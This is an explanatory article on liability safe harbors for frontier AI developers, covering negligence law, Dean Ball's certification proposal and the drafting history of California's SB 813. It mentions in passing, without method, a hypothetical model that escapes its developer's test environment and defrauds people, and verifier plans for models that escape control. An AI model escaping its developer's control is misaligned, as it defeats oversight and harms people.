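# Liability safe harbors for AI developers who meet certified safety standards

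## How liability law treats AI harm now, and the bargain offered to developers

A liability safe harbor protects a defendant from some or all liability if it has met stated conditions. Several proposals would give this protection to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. To qualify, a developer would need a government body, or a private body licensed by the government, to examine its safety practices and certify that they meet a safety standard. In return, people harmed through the developer's models would lose some or all of their power to sue it. The best-known proposal, California's SB 813, began in 2025 as a near-total shield from liability but became law in September 2026 without that protection.

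AI policy writers also use "safe harbor" to mean legal protection for outside researchers, who test models for flaws and fear that the developer will sue them or close their accounts. A liability safe harbor instead protects the developer from claims by people who have been harmed.

### What an injured person must prove

A tort is a wrongful act that harms another person or their property, and for which the victim can sue for compensation. In the United States, tort law is mainly state law that judges have built up case by case, and it applies to new technologies without new legislation. Ramakrishnan concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence, or liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

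A plaintiff in a negligence case has to prove four things: that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered damage of a kind the law compensates. A hypothetical case from *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) helps illustrate all four. A company releases a powerful general-purpose model without carefully checking how criminals might abuse it or adding reasonably effective safeguards. A criminal then uses the model to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage to other people's property.

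The owner of a ruined machine could point to the machine as the damage. She would also have little trouble establishing duty, since everyone owes reasonable care to people whose bodies or property their activities foreseeably endanger. To prove breach, she would have to show that the developer fell below the standard of care, the level of caution the law requires, using the tests it skipped and the safeguards it left out as evidence. To prove causation, she would have to show that the criminal could not have built or used the worm if the developer had taken those precautions.

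The suit could easily fail on causation. The worm is a case of user misuse, meaning harm that a customer causes to others by using a model wrongfully, and courts now tend to free a defendant from liability if it could not have foreseen what the third party did. AI companies have acknowledged that misuse is possible, which makes it harder for them to call it unforeseeable. But foreseeability is a flexible concept, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, and some courts have shielded gun manufacturers even from liability for misuse they could foresee. Another obstacle is that victims may never find out that AI played a part, for example when a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login.

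When the loss is purely financial or emotional, a plaintiff may be unable to show even that the developer owed a duty of care. Suppose a developer carelessly builds an AI sales agent and the agent defrauds a consumer. Ramakrishnan argues that current negligence law gives the consumer no claim against the developer, because a duty to avoid that sort of harm exists only in narrow circumstances. He wants courts to expand that duty.

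Two other doctrines might apply, and either would add to developers' exposure. Strict liability makes defendants pay for harm from abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, even if they took all due care, but courts rarely add new activities to this category. Product liability makes sellers pay for injuries from defective products, under a mix of strict and negligence-like rules that varies by state. However, according to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

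The first large group of lawsuits over general-purpose models concerns chatbots. In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit against the maker of the Character.AI chatbots, to proceed. By January 2026 the company and Google had agreed to settle it and four related cases. Ramakrishnan lists nine complaints that plaintiffs filed against OpenAI between August and December 2025. One concerns a teenager's suicide. Another concerns a man who killed his mother; it alleges that the chatbot had endorsed his delusions about her. Settlements set no precedent, so the *Garcia* settlement leaves open what reasonable care requires of a company that builds such a model.

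### What compliance with a standard is worth in court

In most American courts, complying with a recognized safety standard helps a developer argue that it did not breach its duty of care, but it does not settle the question.

The classic authority is a shipping case, *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale came up off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. The master of another tow had received a forecast of the change in weather and put in behind the Delaware Breakwater, and three more tows followed him. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* had no working radio receivers and sailed on. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable on appeal in a federal court in New York.

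Only one line supplied its tugs with radio receivers, according to the extracts from the opinion in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, written for an economics course. The others relied on their crews, some of whom brought their own sets aboard. Hand wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. The case did not require such a broad statement, because he also found that there was no settled custom about radios. Later courts have nonetheless treated the statement as the rule.

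The same rule covers formal technical standards. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed reported decisions on technologies from railroads to digital platforms. They found that complying with a standard almost never settled a case, and that failing to comply rarely did so alone. They acknowledge that their sample is fairly small and disclose that they used ChatGPT to help research and draft the article, but the doctrine they describe is orthodox.

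Safety statutes carry more weight, though mostly against the defendant. If a law requires headlights at night and a driver without them hits someone, the violation can by itself establish breach, but a driver with headlights on may still have driven carelessly. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts typically treat regulatory compliance as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability.

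Product liability has a version of this rule in section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, summarizes judge-made law in the Restatements, which courts often follow though they are not binding. Under section 4, a product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risk that the rule addresses. If the product complies, the jury may consider that but still find a defect. Under the commentary, a court may treat compliance as conclusive if the rule is recent, deals with the very feature at issue, and resulted from full, expert deliberation. The court should give compliance little or no weight if false or missing information tainted that process. Section 4 covers statutes and regulations, so a private body's certificate would not fall under it unless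 a legislature gave the certificate legal force.

The general rule has exceptions in both directions. In Pennsylvania, a manufacturer in a product liability case cannot even tell the jury that it met industry and government standards, as Justice Mundy (2023) reaffirmed in an opinion for the state's supreme court. In medicine, at the other extreme, the customary practice of competent doctors defines the standard of care. But Hurwitz and Lu observe that courts mostly give this deference to professions that license and discipline their own members, and the engineers who build AI models do not belong to one.

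A developer that follows the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, can therefore present this to a jury as evidence of prudence. Hurwitz and Lu doubt that it should count for much. Custom deserves respect because it reflects what an industry has learned from its accidents, and AI standards were written before much of that learning could happen. Following a standard protects a developer outright only if a legislature provides for it. The US Supreme Court has held that federal law bars certain state tort claims over medical devices that went through full federal approval, because Congress had said so expressly. It refused to infer a similar bar for drug labels merely because a federal agency regulates them.

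### Certification in exchange for protection

Under the proposals for AI safe harbors, a legislature would make that express provision. A developer would accept outside scrutiny of its safety practices, and in return certification would give it more protection in court than compliance does now.

The institutional half of the idea, competing private regulators, comes from *Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They proposed that governments license private regulators, which would compete for companies to oversee. Companies could choose and switch regulators but could not go without one ("targets must choose a regulator"). Dean Ball kept the competing regulators but made participation voluntary, and he added protection from lawsuits to give companies a reason to join.

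*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, April 2025) set out the plan. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a new non-profit exploring private governance of AI, and at two policy research organizations, the Mercatus Center and the Foundation for American Innovation. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he disclosed that Fathom might pursue similar state policy and said he had neither drafted nor reviewed any bill. His proposal has seven parts. The version below uses "verifier" for what he calls a private governance body, a private organization that assesses developers against safety standards.

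1. A legislature authorizes a government commission to license verifiers that have technical and legal credibility and have demonstrated their independence from industry.
2. Developers may opt in. A verifier certifies that a developer meets the technical standards for safety and security that the verifier has published, and audits the developer once a year.
3. A certified developer receives a safe harbor from all tort liability for harm that others cause by misusing its models.
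4. The commission periodically audits each verifier and decides whether to renew its license.
5. The safe harbor does not apply if the developer's behavior was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent in the legal sense.
6. A verifier can revoke a developer's protection for non-compliance.
7. The commission can revoke the license of a verifier that has behaved negligently, for example by ignoring a developer's violations.

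Parts 3 and 5 determine how much the victim gives up. Today, the owner of the machine the worm ruined can win by proving ordinary carelessness. Against a certified developer, she would have to prove recklessness, deceit, or gross negligence, which is a far more serious departure from reasonable care than ordinary carelessness. She could still sue the criminal, but she would recover money only if he could be found and could pay. It is curious that the plan has no compensation fund, because Ball complains that only about half of the money awarded in tort litigation reaches victims. He puts the share at 85 percent for the federal vaccine injury program.

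The newsletter version lifted all tort liability in the state that adopted the plan. The paper protects developers only when users misuse a model, and leaves them liable if, for example, a model escapes from their own test environment and defrauds people.

Ball does not object to tort law in general, but he argues that it suits a platform technology badly when customers cause the harm. He also worries that, if nothing changes, judges and juries with no particular expertise will set the first real standards for AI development, in whatever order accidents bring them cases. Plaintiffs will also tend to sue the richest company involved. His example is Manus, a Chinese startup's AI agent that ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business had deployed Manus and hurt someone, he thinks Anthropic would have been by far the easiest target, however small its part in the harm.

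The scheme is optional, so Ball presents it as a market test in which developers can compare it with ordinary liability and choose. The test is flawed because developers' choices would show which system suits them, while people injured by the misuse of a model would have no say.

The plan would also take a decision away from the courts. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a jury can find a company negligent even if it did everything its industry expected, on the ground that the whole industry was too lax. Juries would no longer decide that question when a certified developer is sued for ordinary negligence over misuse. Instead, the verifier would judge whether the standard was good enough, as would the commission when it reviews the verifier's license. Van der Merwe and colleagues, writing about regulation in general a year before Ball, accept that a legislature may let compliance insulate developers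 from tort suits, but they urge caution because courts can judge precautions case by case as the technology changes, and an industry may find many courts in many states harder to influence than a single agency. Ball relies on competition among verifiers to keep the standards current, and on the threat in part 7 to keep them strict, since all of a verifier's clients lose their protection if it loses its license.

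## Four strengths of protection, from immunity to evidence in court

From strongest to weakest, certification can give a developer immunity, an affirmative defense, a rebuttable presumption that it took due care, or evidence to put before the jury. Ball's plan would give certified developers something close to immunity. SB 813 moved down through the three weaker kinds of protection between March 2025 and September 2026.

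The four strengths of protection differ in who has to prove what, as this invented lawsuit shows. A gang uses a certified AI model to imitate the managers of a pension fund by phone and email, and persuades the fund's staff to wire out $50 million. The gang disappears, and the fund sues the developer for negligence. Four months earlier, an engineer at the developer had warned her managers that criminals could easily get around the model's fraud filter, and one replied that the fix could wait until after the next release. The model held its certificate throughout. Assume three things that a real developer would dispute: that the developer owed the fund a duty of care, that stolen money counts as property damage, and that a working filter would have stopped the gang.

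Without a safe harbor, those messages are strong evidence of breach. If they give the fund a 60 percent chance of winning at trial, its claim is worth about $30 million in settlement talks, before legal costs. Ball points out that the vast majority of tort cases end in settlement or dismissal, so a safe harbor matters mainly because it changes a claim's settlement value.

### Immunity

Under immunity, a covered claim fails however careless the developer was. The developer has to show only that it qualifies for the protection and that the statute covers the claim. The fund's best evidence, which concerns the developer's carelessness, is therefore irrelevant.

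The developer would ask the judge to dismiss the suit at the outset. If the state kept a public register of certified models, the judge could look this one up. The case would end before discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, so the fund might never learn that the messages existed. The developer might settle for a small sum to avoid the cost of a motion, but it would have no reason to pay millions.

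### An affirmative defense

An affirmative defense is a fact that defeats the claim if the defendant proves it. For example, a man who admits throwing a punch can win the lawsuit by proving that he acted in self-defense. The plaintiff still has to prove her own case, but doing so doesn't guarantee that she wins.

The strength of such a defense depends on which fact the defendant has to prove, and the fact SB 813 originally required was easy to prove. The bill's text of March 26, 2025, as summarized in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), covered suits over personal injury or property damage caused by an AI model or application. Defendants would have "an affirmative defense to liability" if the model or application was certified at the time of the plaintiff's injuries by a multistakeholder regulatory organization (MRO), the bill's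 name for a state-designated verifier. The only exception was for "claims of intentional misconduct".

The developer did not have to prove that it was following the verifier's standard on the day of the injury, let alone that it had been careful. The committee's staff fairly called the result "near total immunity". Three advocacy groups that opposed the bill pointed out that the defense would hold even if the verifier had already begun to decertify the developer or the Attorney General had moved to cancel the verifier's designation. A stricter bill could have required the developer to prove actual compliance. The fund could then have argued that leaving a known flaw in the filter violated the standard, and the developer would have had to open its files to respond.

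Under the March text, the developer produces its certificate and asks for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when no fact that matters is in dispute. The fund can contest little except whether the certificate covered this version of the model. It may have grounds to contest that, because developers change their models constantly (nearly every week, according to Ball). But the fund cannot use the exception, because postponing a repair is not the same as intending a fraud.

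So the developer wins before trial, but later than it would under immunity, and by then the fund may have obtained embarrassing documents. If the fund's lawyers think there is a 5 percent chance that an update fell outside the certificate, the claim is worth about $1.5 million (5 percent of $30 million).

### A rebuttable presumption

After the committee's criticism, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed in April 2025 to replace the affirmative defense with "a rebuttable presumption of due care" for the developer of a certified model. The May 1 version, as described in the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), contained a presumption that the developer "exercised reasonable care", which means the same thing.

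A presumption is a conclusion that the court must draw once someone has proved some other fact. Under the amendment, if a developer proved certification, the court would presume that it had taken due care. A presumption is rebuttable if the other side can defeat it with enough evidence. California recognizes two kinds of rebuttable presumption, which differ in how much evidence is needed to defeat them. Justia's *2009 California Evidence Code* reproduces the rules in sections 603 to 606.

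One kind of presumption affects only the burden of producing evidence and serves no policy beyond helping the court decide the case. Under section 604, the jury must treat the presumed fact as true until the other side introduces evidence that could support the opposite finding. After that, the jury weighs the evidence without regard to the presumption. For example, if Ann paid Bob money, the law presumes that she owed it to him. If Ann then produces a letter in which Bob asks her for a loan, the presumption no longer applies and the jury decides what the payment was for.

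The other kind of presumption affects the burden of proof and exists to serve some wider policy, such as the stability of marriages or of titles to property. The party it operates against must prove that the presumed fact is false. For example, the law presumes that a ceremonial marriage is valid, so a person who disputes the marriage must persuade the court that it is invalid, not just raise a doubt.

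The amendment to SB 813 did not specify which kind of presumption it created. As the California Law Revision Commission explained when the code was new, California courts classify unlabeled presumptions as cases arise, and they do so by the presumption's purpose. A developer would have argued that this one served a public policy, encouraging certification, and so shifted the burden of proof. The fund would have pointed to the amendment's next sentence, which said the presumption "may be overcome by the introduction of admissible evidence the court finds is contrary". That wording suggests the weaker kind, and the presumption may be weaker still. Section 604 at least requires evidence from which a jury could find carelessness, but the amendment, read literally, would have let a plaintiff overcome the presumption with a single email or one expert's opinion that the safeguards were poor.

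In a negligence suit, however, the classification would hardly have mattered. The plaintiff already has to prove that the developer was careless, so a presumption that shifts the burden of proof to her gives her a burden she already has. A presumption that instead requires her to produce some evidence of carelessness also adds little, because she would lose without that evidence anyway.

The amendment could have made a difference in marginal cases. Courts sometimes let a jury infer negligence from the accident itself, as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window, and the presumption of due care would have helped the developer rebut that inference. It would not have helped against a strict liability claim, because due care is no defense to one. The affirmative defense of March 2025 would have defeated both negligence and strict liability claims.

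The pension fund's case therefore goes ahead much as it would without a safe harbor. The fund obtains the messages in discovery, the judge finds that they contradict the presumption, and the jury decides whether the developer was careless. The developer may still show the jury its certificate as ordinary evidence. The claim is worth close to the original $30 million.

The Appropriations Committee's staff thought the presumption might lead more people to sue, which is hard to follow, since the presumption favored the defendant. More plausibly, they also expected more complex proceedings, at about $10,500 in court staff costs for each eight-hour day.

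A legislature could strengthen a presumption by raising the standard of proof needed to defeat it. California does this for property. Under section 662, the holder of the legal title is presumed to be the full owner unless there is "clear and convincing proof" otherwise. Civil plaintiffs normally have to show only that their version is more likely than not. If the fund had to prove carelessness to the higher standard, its chance of winning might fall from 60 to 40 percent, and the value of its claim from $30 million to $20 million. No version of SB 813 included this higher standard.

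### Evidence for the jury

At the weakest level, certification is admissible evidence. The judge lets the jury hear about it, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. The court draws no automatic conclusion in the developer's favor, and neither side's burden of proof changes.

The January 5, 2026, version of SB 813 contained no liability protection, according to the summary in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). In July, an Assembly committee restored a sentence about lawsuits, and a revised form of it became law in September. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applies to any action alleging that a defendant's development, modification or use of an AI system or model caused harm. In such an action, "the fact that an audit has been performed in accordance with a standard" identified under the act is "relevant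 to, but not conclusive of, the action".

A clause admitting the audit as evidence changes little in negligence cases, where compliance with a recognized standard already counts as evidence without settling the matter, though it spares the developer an argument about whether the audit is relevant. A similar clause would do more in Pennsylvania, where it would presumably lift the ban on evidence of compliance with standards in product liability cases, at least for AI audits.

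The clause requires only that someone performed an audit, not that the developer passed it, so a plaintiff could try to use a bad audit against the developer. The act defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, so an audit might be thorough without covering the fraud filter. The July draft, printed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), referred to an audit performed "on the system or model". The enacted clause omits those words, which further loosens the link between the audit and the harm.

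Under a separate provision, the act does not create liability "solely for failure to comply" with one of its standards. A plaintiff therefore can't win just by showing that a developer fell short of a standard, but the provision doesn't stop her from citing the shortfall as evidence of carelessness.

A legal commentary on Mondaq (2026) calls the clause's meaning unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. That term is imprecise, because compensation depends on the victim's loss, and a developer does not owe less for having been careful in other respects. An audit could help persuade a jury that there was no breach. It could also weigh against punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad behavior. But a developer found in breach still owes the pension fund the full $50 million.

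In the fund's lawsuit, the developer tells the jury about its audit and the fund reads out the messages. The fund can add that the auditors finished before the engineer gave the warning, or that they never examined the filter. The jury probably finds a breach. An audit might lower the fund's chances of winning by a few percentage points, but the developer faces about as much pressure to settle as it would if SB 813 had never passed.

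### Exceptions for serious fault

Statutes that protect defendants usually withdraw the protection when the defendant behaved badly enough. Intentional misconduct means the defendant wanted to cause the harm or knew it was almost certain to follow. Recklessness means the defendant knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway. Gross negligence is extreme carelessness, even if the defendant never noticed the risk.

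The March 2025 version of SB 813 made an exception to its liability protection only for intentional misconduct. Three advocacy groups, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity, objected that a developer under commercial pressure could recklessly cut corners and still be protected. In their example, an armed AI drone accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. If the system was certified, the developer would owe the families nothing unless it had intended to hit the plane.

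Ball's plan removes the protection for recklessness, deceit and gross negligence, so the pension fund would have a real case. The engineer's message shows that her managers knew about the risk, and the reply shows that they chose to accept it. Whether that amounts to recklessness would depend on how serious the warning was and how long the delay lasted. If the fund has a 30 percent chance of proving it, the claim is worth $15 million, ten times its value under the March bill. The exceptions can therefore matter more to victims than whether the protection is labeled an immunity or a defense in the statute.

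An exception that depends on what the developer knew discourages companies from looking for dangers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the March bill would give a business that deployed a certified model a reason not to investigate the model's risks, so that nobody could later show that the business had caused harm on purpose. An exception for recklessness has the same weakness, because if the developer in the example had never let anyone test the filter, it would have had no warning to ignore. Adding an exception for gross negligence solves much of the problem, because failing to test a fraud filter at all may itself be extreme carelessness.

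Broad exceptions also bring back some of the litigation that the safe harbor was meant to prevent. A plaintiff needs internal documents to prove recklessness but cannot get them until a judge allows discovery. If judges accept a general allegation of recklessness, plaintiffs will make one in every case, and certified developers will still face discovery. If judges require specific facts, very few plaintiffs will reach discovery without a whistleblower. A legislature would have to choose between these two standards.

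### Protection up to a threshold

Ball also suggests varying the strength of protection with the size of the harm. A certified developer could have full protection for incidents that cause, for instance, less than $500 million in property damage or fewer than some number of deaths. Above that threshold, it would have either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection.

The pension fund's $50 million loss is well below the threshold, so the fund could not sue unless it proved one of the exceptions. A bank that lost $600 million to the same trick could sue, and could use the same messages to overcome a presumption like SB 813's. This arrangement allows lawsuits over disasters and protects developers from ordinary claims, but it is hard on the fund, which may be ruined by its loss.

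Someone also has to measure the harm to determine whether it meets the threshold. Litigation normally does that, but the safe harbor is meant to avoid litigation, so Ball says the statute would have to name a neutral third party to estimate the damage first. It can also be unclear how many incidents have occurred. Suppose a dozen gangs exploit the same weak filter and steal $50 million each. The victims can sue if this counts as one incident totaling $600 million, but not if it counts as twelve separate incidents. Misuse of AI may well take this form, because many criminals can exploit the same flaw in a widely used model.

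Another variant would replace the full safe harbor with the presumption and apply it to all tort claims, including those arising from a developer's own use of its models. Ball expects that some companies would then decline to take part. If the presumption were as easy to overcome as the one in SB 813, companies would seem to have little reason to join for the legal protection alone.

### Can courts already do this?

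The Consumer Attorneys of California, an association of plaintiffs' lawyers, opposed the March 2025 bill, arguing that courts did not need it. Judges and juries already hear about a defendant's compliance with safety standards when they decide whether it acted reasonably. A company that follows a verifier's meaningful standards can argue that it fulfilled its duty of care. The association argued that injured people should not lose their rights because a verifier's standards are inadequate. On this view, an affirmative defense matters only when the standard is too weak to convince a jury.

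Supporters answered that developers need to know their liability in advance. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the bill for offering predictability without a burden of frivolous lawsuits, and the law firm Pillsbury thought it would reduce regulatory uncertainty. Ball, who makes the argument most fully, writes that so few tort cases reach trial that there is little precedent, and that courts have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. He says uncertainty about liability in the 1980s left makers of vaccines and airplanes, day care providers and municipalities unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to find it. He fears that one bad ruling could set American AI development back by well over a month while the country is competing with China.

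Ball had argued the same point with a reader in the comments of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He wrote that highly technical decisions should not rest with "random judges and juries". The reader answered that juries should be free to disagree with an industry's standards, since the companies that write them have money at stake. But the reader conceded that a system where the government oversees the private standard-setters "does indeed look much better" than one where the industry sets its own rules.

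The Consumer Attorneys are right that existing law can give a developer credit for meeting a good standard. But the developer gets that credit only after discovery and perhaps a trial, and one jury's verdict does not bind the next jury. The present rule can therefore reach fair results, but developers may not be able to predict them.

The predictability argument for safe harbors has a weakness too. Much of developers' uncertainty today is about what a court will count as reasonable care, and a respected published standard would reduce that uncertainty even if it served only as evidence. Removing the rest requires protection strong enough for a certificate to end a case early. Immunity can do that, and so could the affirmative defense of March 2025. The presumption that replaced that defense would have added a hearing and then left the outcome to the jury. A legislature that wants to give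 developers certainty has to accept that some plaintiffs will lose even when they have evidence that the developer ignored a warning.

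## California's SB 813, from liability shield to voluntary audits

SB 813 went through eleven versions between February 2025 and September 2026, and only two of them would have protected developers from lawsuits. Senator McNerney introduced it on February 21, 2025, as a bill requiring occupational therapists to keep patient records for ten years instead of seven. On March 26 he replaced that text with a plan for certifying AI models. California legislators often use minor bills as placeholders because the deadline for introducing new bills falls in February.

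### The March 2025 plan

Under the March text, reprinted in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813 Latest Draft* (2025), the Attorney General had to designate at least one MRO. Each applicant submitted a plan, and the Attorney General decided whether the plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk" by considering the applicant's staff, the rigor of its testing methods, its independence from the AI industry, and the part of the industry it meant to serve.

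The plan covered most of what a regulation would normally specify. It described how the applicant would audit developers and handle particular dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, malign persuasion, and models that act autonomously or escape their developer's control. It also specified how long a certificate would last, how large a model update would require a new one, and what would happen to a developer that stopped complying. The Attorney General could reject a plan but could not modify it, so each MRO would have written its own standard, and two MROs could have certified competing models against different standards.

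A designation lasted three years. The Attorney General could revoke it earlier on any of five grounds:

- The MRO's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The MRO systematically failed to follow its plan.
- A material change compromised its independence from the AI industry.
- New technology had made its methods obsolete.
- A model or application that it had certified caused significant harm.

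These grounds look broad, but the Attorney General would have had trouble finding out whether any of them applied. Each MRO was to audit its own independence every year, covering its board, funding, resources and the role of civil society in its work, and report the results to the Attorney General along with an annual summary of its certifications. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff pointed out that the bill provided for no monitoring beyond these reports. Several groups also doubted that the Attorney General's office had the money or technical knowledge to judge a plan.

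### Who supported and opposed the shield

Fathom, the non-profit where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill, which in California means that it proposed the legislation and campaigned for it. Fathom told the committee's staff that probably only a handful of organizations had the expertise to become MROs, and that it was one of them. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy and its two allies said it was unclear whether any organization in the country could qualify, "other than perhaps the sponsor".

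Since the Attorney General had to designate somebody, Fathom had a good chance of receiving the first license, and for a while it might have held the only one. That was a conflict of interest and a reason to want strict rules on independence, but the March text set no threshold for it. The conflict doesn't show that the plan was bad, because the few people who know how to test advanced models are also the most likely to have ideas about licensing the testers.

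Fathom and 21 individuals supported the bill. A group of academics and civil society experts among the 21 wrote that AI was hard for a traditional agency to regulate because nobody could forecast what it would be able to do or when. They argued that independent experts could write strong standards and still answer to government leaders.

It may seem odd that technology trade groups opposed a bill that would have protected their members from lawsuits. None of the objections that the Judiciary Committee's staff quoted from them concerned the shield. The trade groups cared about who would write the standards:

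- TechNet, which lobbies for technology companies, wanted California to rely on established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. It feared that academics would dominate the MROs and would stress public disclosure over the testing that companies do internally.
- The California Chamber of Commerce objected to shutting industry out of the MROs. It also thought that the Attorney General's office was the wrong agency for a technical job, and that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were too vague to apply.

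Another reason is probably that a voluntary certificate can become compulsory in practice once customers, insurers and juries expect one, so even a company that did not want the shield would have to meet the standard. The Chamber made roughly this point in 2026, when it asked whether the state's standards would become "de facto regulatory benchmarks".

The Consumer Attorneys and the civil society coalition opposed the bill mainly because of what it would take from injured people. The coalition also objected to giving private bodies public authority under such loose instructions. An MRO could mislead the Attorney General if the error was not "material", and could depart from its plan if it did not do so "systematically". The coalition preferred that legislators require safety directly, as they do for other dangerous products.

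### The April hearing and the hold in Appropriations

The Judiciary Committee heard the bill on April 29, 2025. Its staff supported independent evaluation of AI models but doubted that developers needed immunity as a reward for it, since certification might be worth having just to earn the trust of consumers, business customers and government purchasing officers.

The staff compared SB 813 with SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of powerful models to adopt safeguards against critical harms. The Legislature passed that bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The staff thought SB 1047 would have set a minimum standard for AI safety, while SB 813 would in effect set a maximum, because developers would do just enough to stay certified and would owe nothing for the damage that followed.

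McNerney accepted amendments in response. The most important replaced the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption. Others required the Attorney General to write minimum requirements for MROs' plans and rules on conflicts of interest, under which MROs would have to disclose their directors, donors and income from certification. The Attorney General could also charge fees to cover the office's costs. The committee then approved the bill by 10 votes to 0, with Wiener voting in favor and three members not voting.

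The amendments partly addressed the critics' objections. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee staff's summary of the revised May 1 text, the Attorney General still had to designate at least one MRO and could not modify a plan. MROs would still audit their own independence. Minimum requirements would at least have let the Attorney General specify in advance what an acceptable plan contained.

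The bill went next to the Appropriations Committee, which considers what legislation will cost the state. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that the committee put the bill on its suspense file, a list of costly bills that it decides on together, on May 12 and held it there on May 23. The legislature took no further action on the bill for seven months.

### When the liability protection disappeared

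McNerney himself removed the presumption in amendments dated January 5, 2026. Three documents support that date. CalMatters's *SB 813* page (2026) prints the bill's versions with deletions and additions run together, and the presumption disappears in the version that first creates a state AI commission. The digest of the January 5 text in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813* (2026) describes the commission but no liability provision. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses also left the presumption out of its January 23 list of what the bill would do.

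The same floor analysis shows how readers get the history wrong. Its cost section still warned that the bill would create "a rebuttable presumption", because staff had copied the estimate from May 2025. Other pages are also misleading. LegiPlex labels the March 2025 text, with its affirmative defense, the "latest draft". GovBuddy's summary of the enacted law describes the commission, which the Legislature had abandoned before enactment. MLex's *California bill creating AI safety commission passes state Senate* (2026) reported that the commission would certify developers, but under the January text it would only designate the private verifiers who would certify them.

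The floor analysis gives no reason for dropping the presumption. Cost may have mattered more than the Judiciary Committee's hostility to immunity, since that committee had already approved the weaker wording. The Appropriations staff had identified two sources of expense in the May 2025 text: the Attorney General's work in designating MROs and extra court time spent on the presumption. The January amendments removed both, and on January 22 the Appropriations Committee, which had blocked the bill, passed it 5 to 2.

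This explanation is only a guess, since a new commission would also cost money. McNerney gave up little by dropping the presumption, because it was so easy to overcome and still drew opposition from people who disliked any liability shield.

### The commission

The January text moved the Attorney General's powers to a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission and renamed the verifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs). It otherwise kept the 2025 design, in which each verifier wrote its own plan, certified models against it, and held its designation for three years. The commission would compare IVOs' standards, keep a public register of them, and advise state agencies that buy or regulate AI.

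McNerney tried to keep the industry out of this commission. The bill would have barred members from working for an AI developer or owning shares in one, except through a fund, and would have made them wait a year after leaving the commission before taking a job with an IVO. They would have received $100 for each day of work.

The Senate passed this version on January 27 by 31 votes to 7. Fathom compared IVOs to the private board that writes American accounting rules and to LEED, the certification scheme for green buildings. TechNet complained that the framework lacked "clear incentives", which was hard to dispute because certification no longer gave developers any advantage in court.

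In June, McNerney rewrote the bill again. A seven-member commission would now write the standards itself: a minimum compliance standard for whether an AI system met the requirements of California law, and an advanced safety standard for whether it went substantially beyond them. Ordinary auditors could apply the minimum standard, while IVOs, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff called "super-auditors", would specialize in the advanced one. The new version reserved two of the commission's seats for representatives of businesses that develop or deploy AI, and dropped the January rules against ties to the industry.

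### AB 1405 and the missing auditors

McNerney also tied SB 813 to AB 1405, a bill by Assembly privacy committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, so that neither would take effect without the other. AB 1405 began in 2025 as a plan to have AI auditors enroll with the state's Government Operations Agency and to let people look up enrolled auditors and report misconduct. Under the new arrangement, according to *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification* from McNerney's office, SB 813 would supply the standards and AB 1405 a registry of auditors who met rules on ethics and financial independence.

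The Assembly committee's staff explained that California might want a registry before it required any audits because no AI bill mandating independent audits had become law in the state. Over two years, legislators had put such mandates into at least five AI bills, including SB 53, the 2025 law that makes large frontier developers publish their safety frameworks. SB 53 and a law on companion chatbots passed only after legislators removed their audit requirements.

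In their letter against AB 1405, the trade groups called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and said nobody had settled how to conduct an audit, how to discipline a bad auditor, or how a court could tell whether to rely on a report. The staff took this argument seriously. If the groups are right, a legislature that wants audits has to create the profession first. The argument is also convenient for companies that would rather not have audits, since auditors are unlikely to appear in large numbers until someone is required to hire them.

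### The new line-up in 2026

The list of opponents changed after the liability shield was removed. In January 2026 the floor analysis still listed the Consumer Attorneys, the three civil society groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organization, as opponents. By July none of them were on the Assembly committee's list of opponents. TechNet and a Los Angeles-area business association opposed the bill outright, and the Chamber opposed it unless McNerney amended it.

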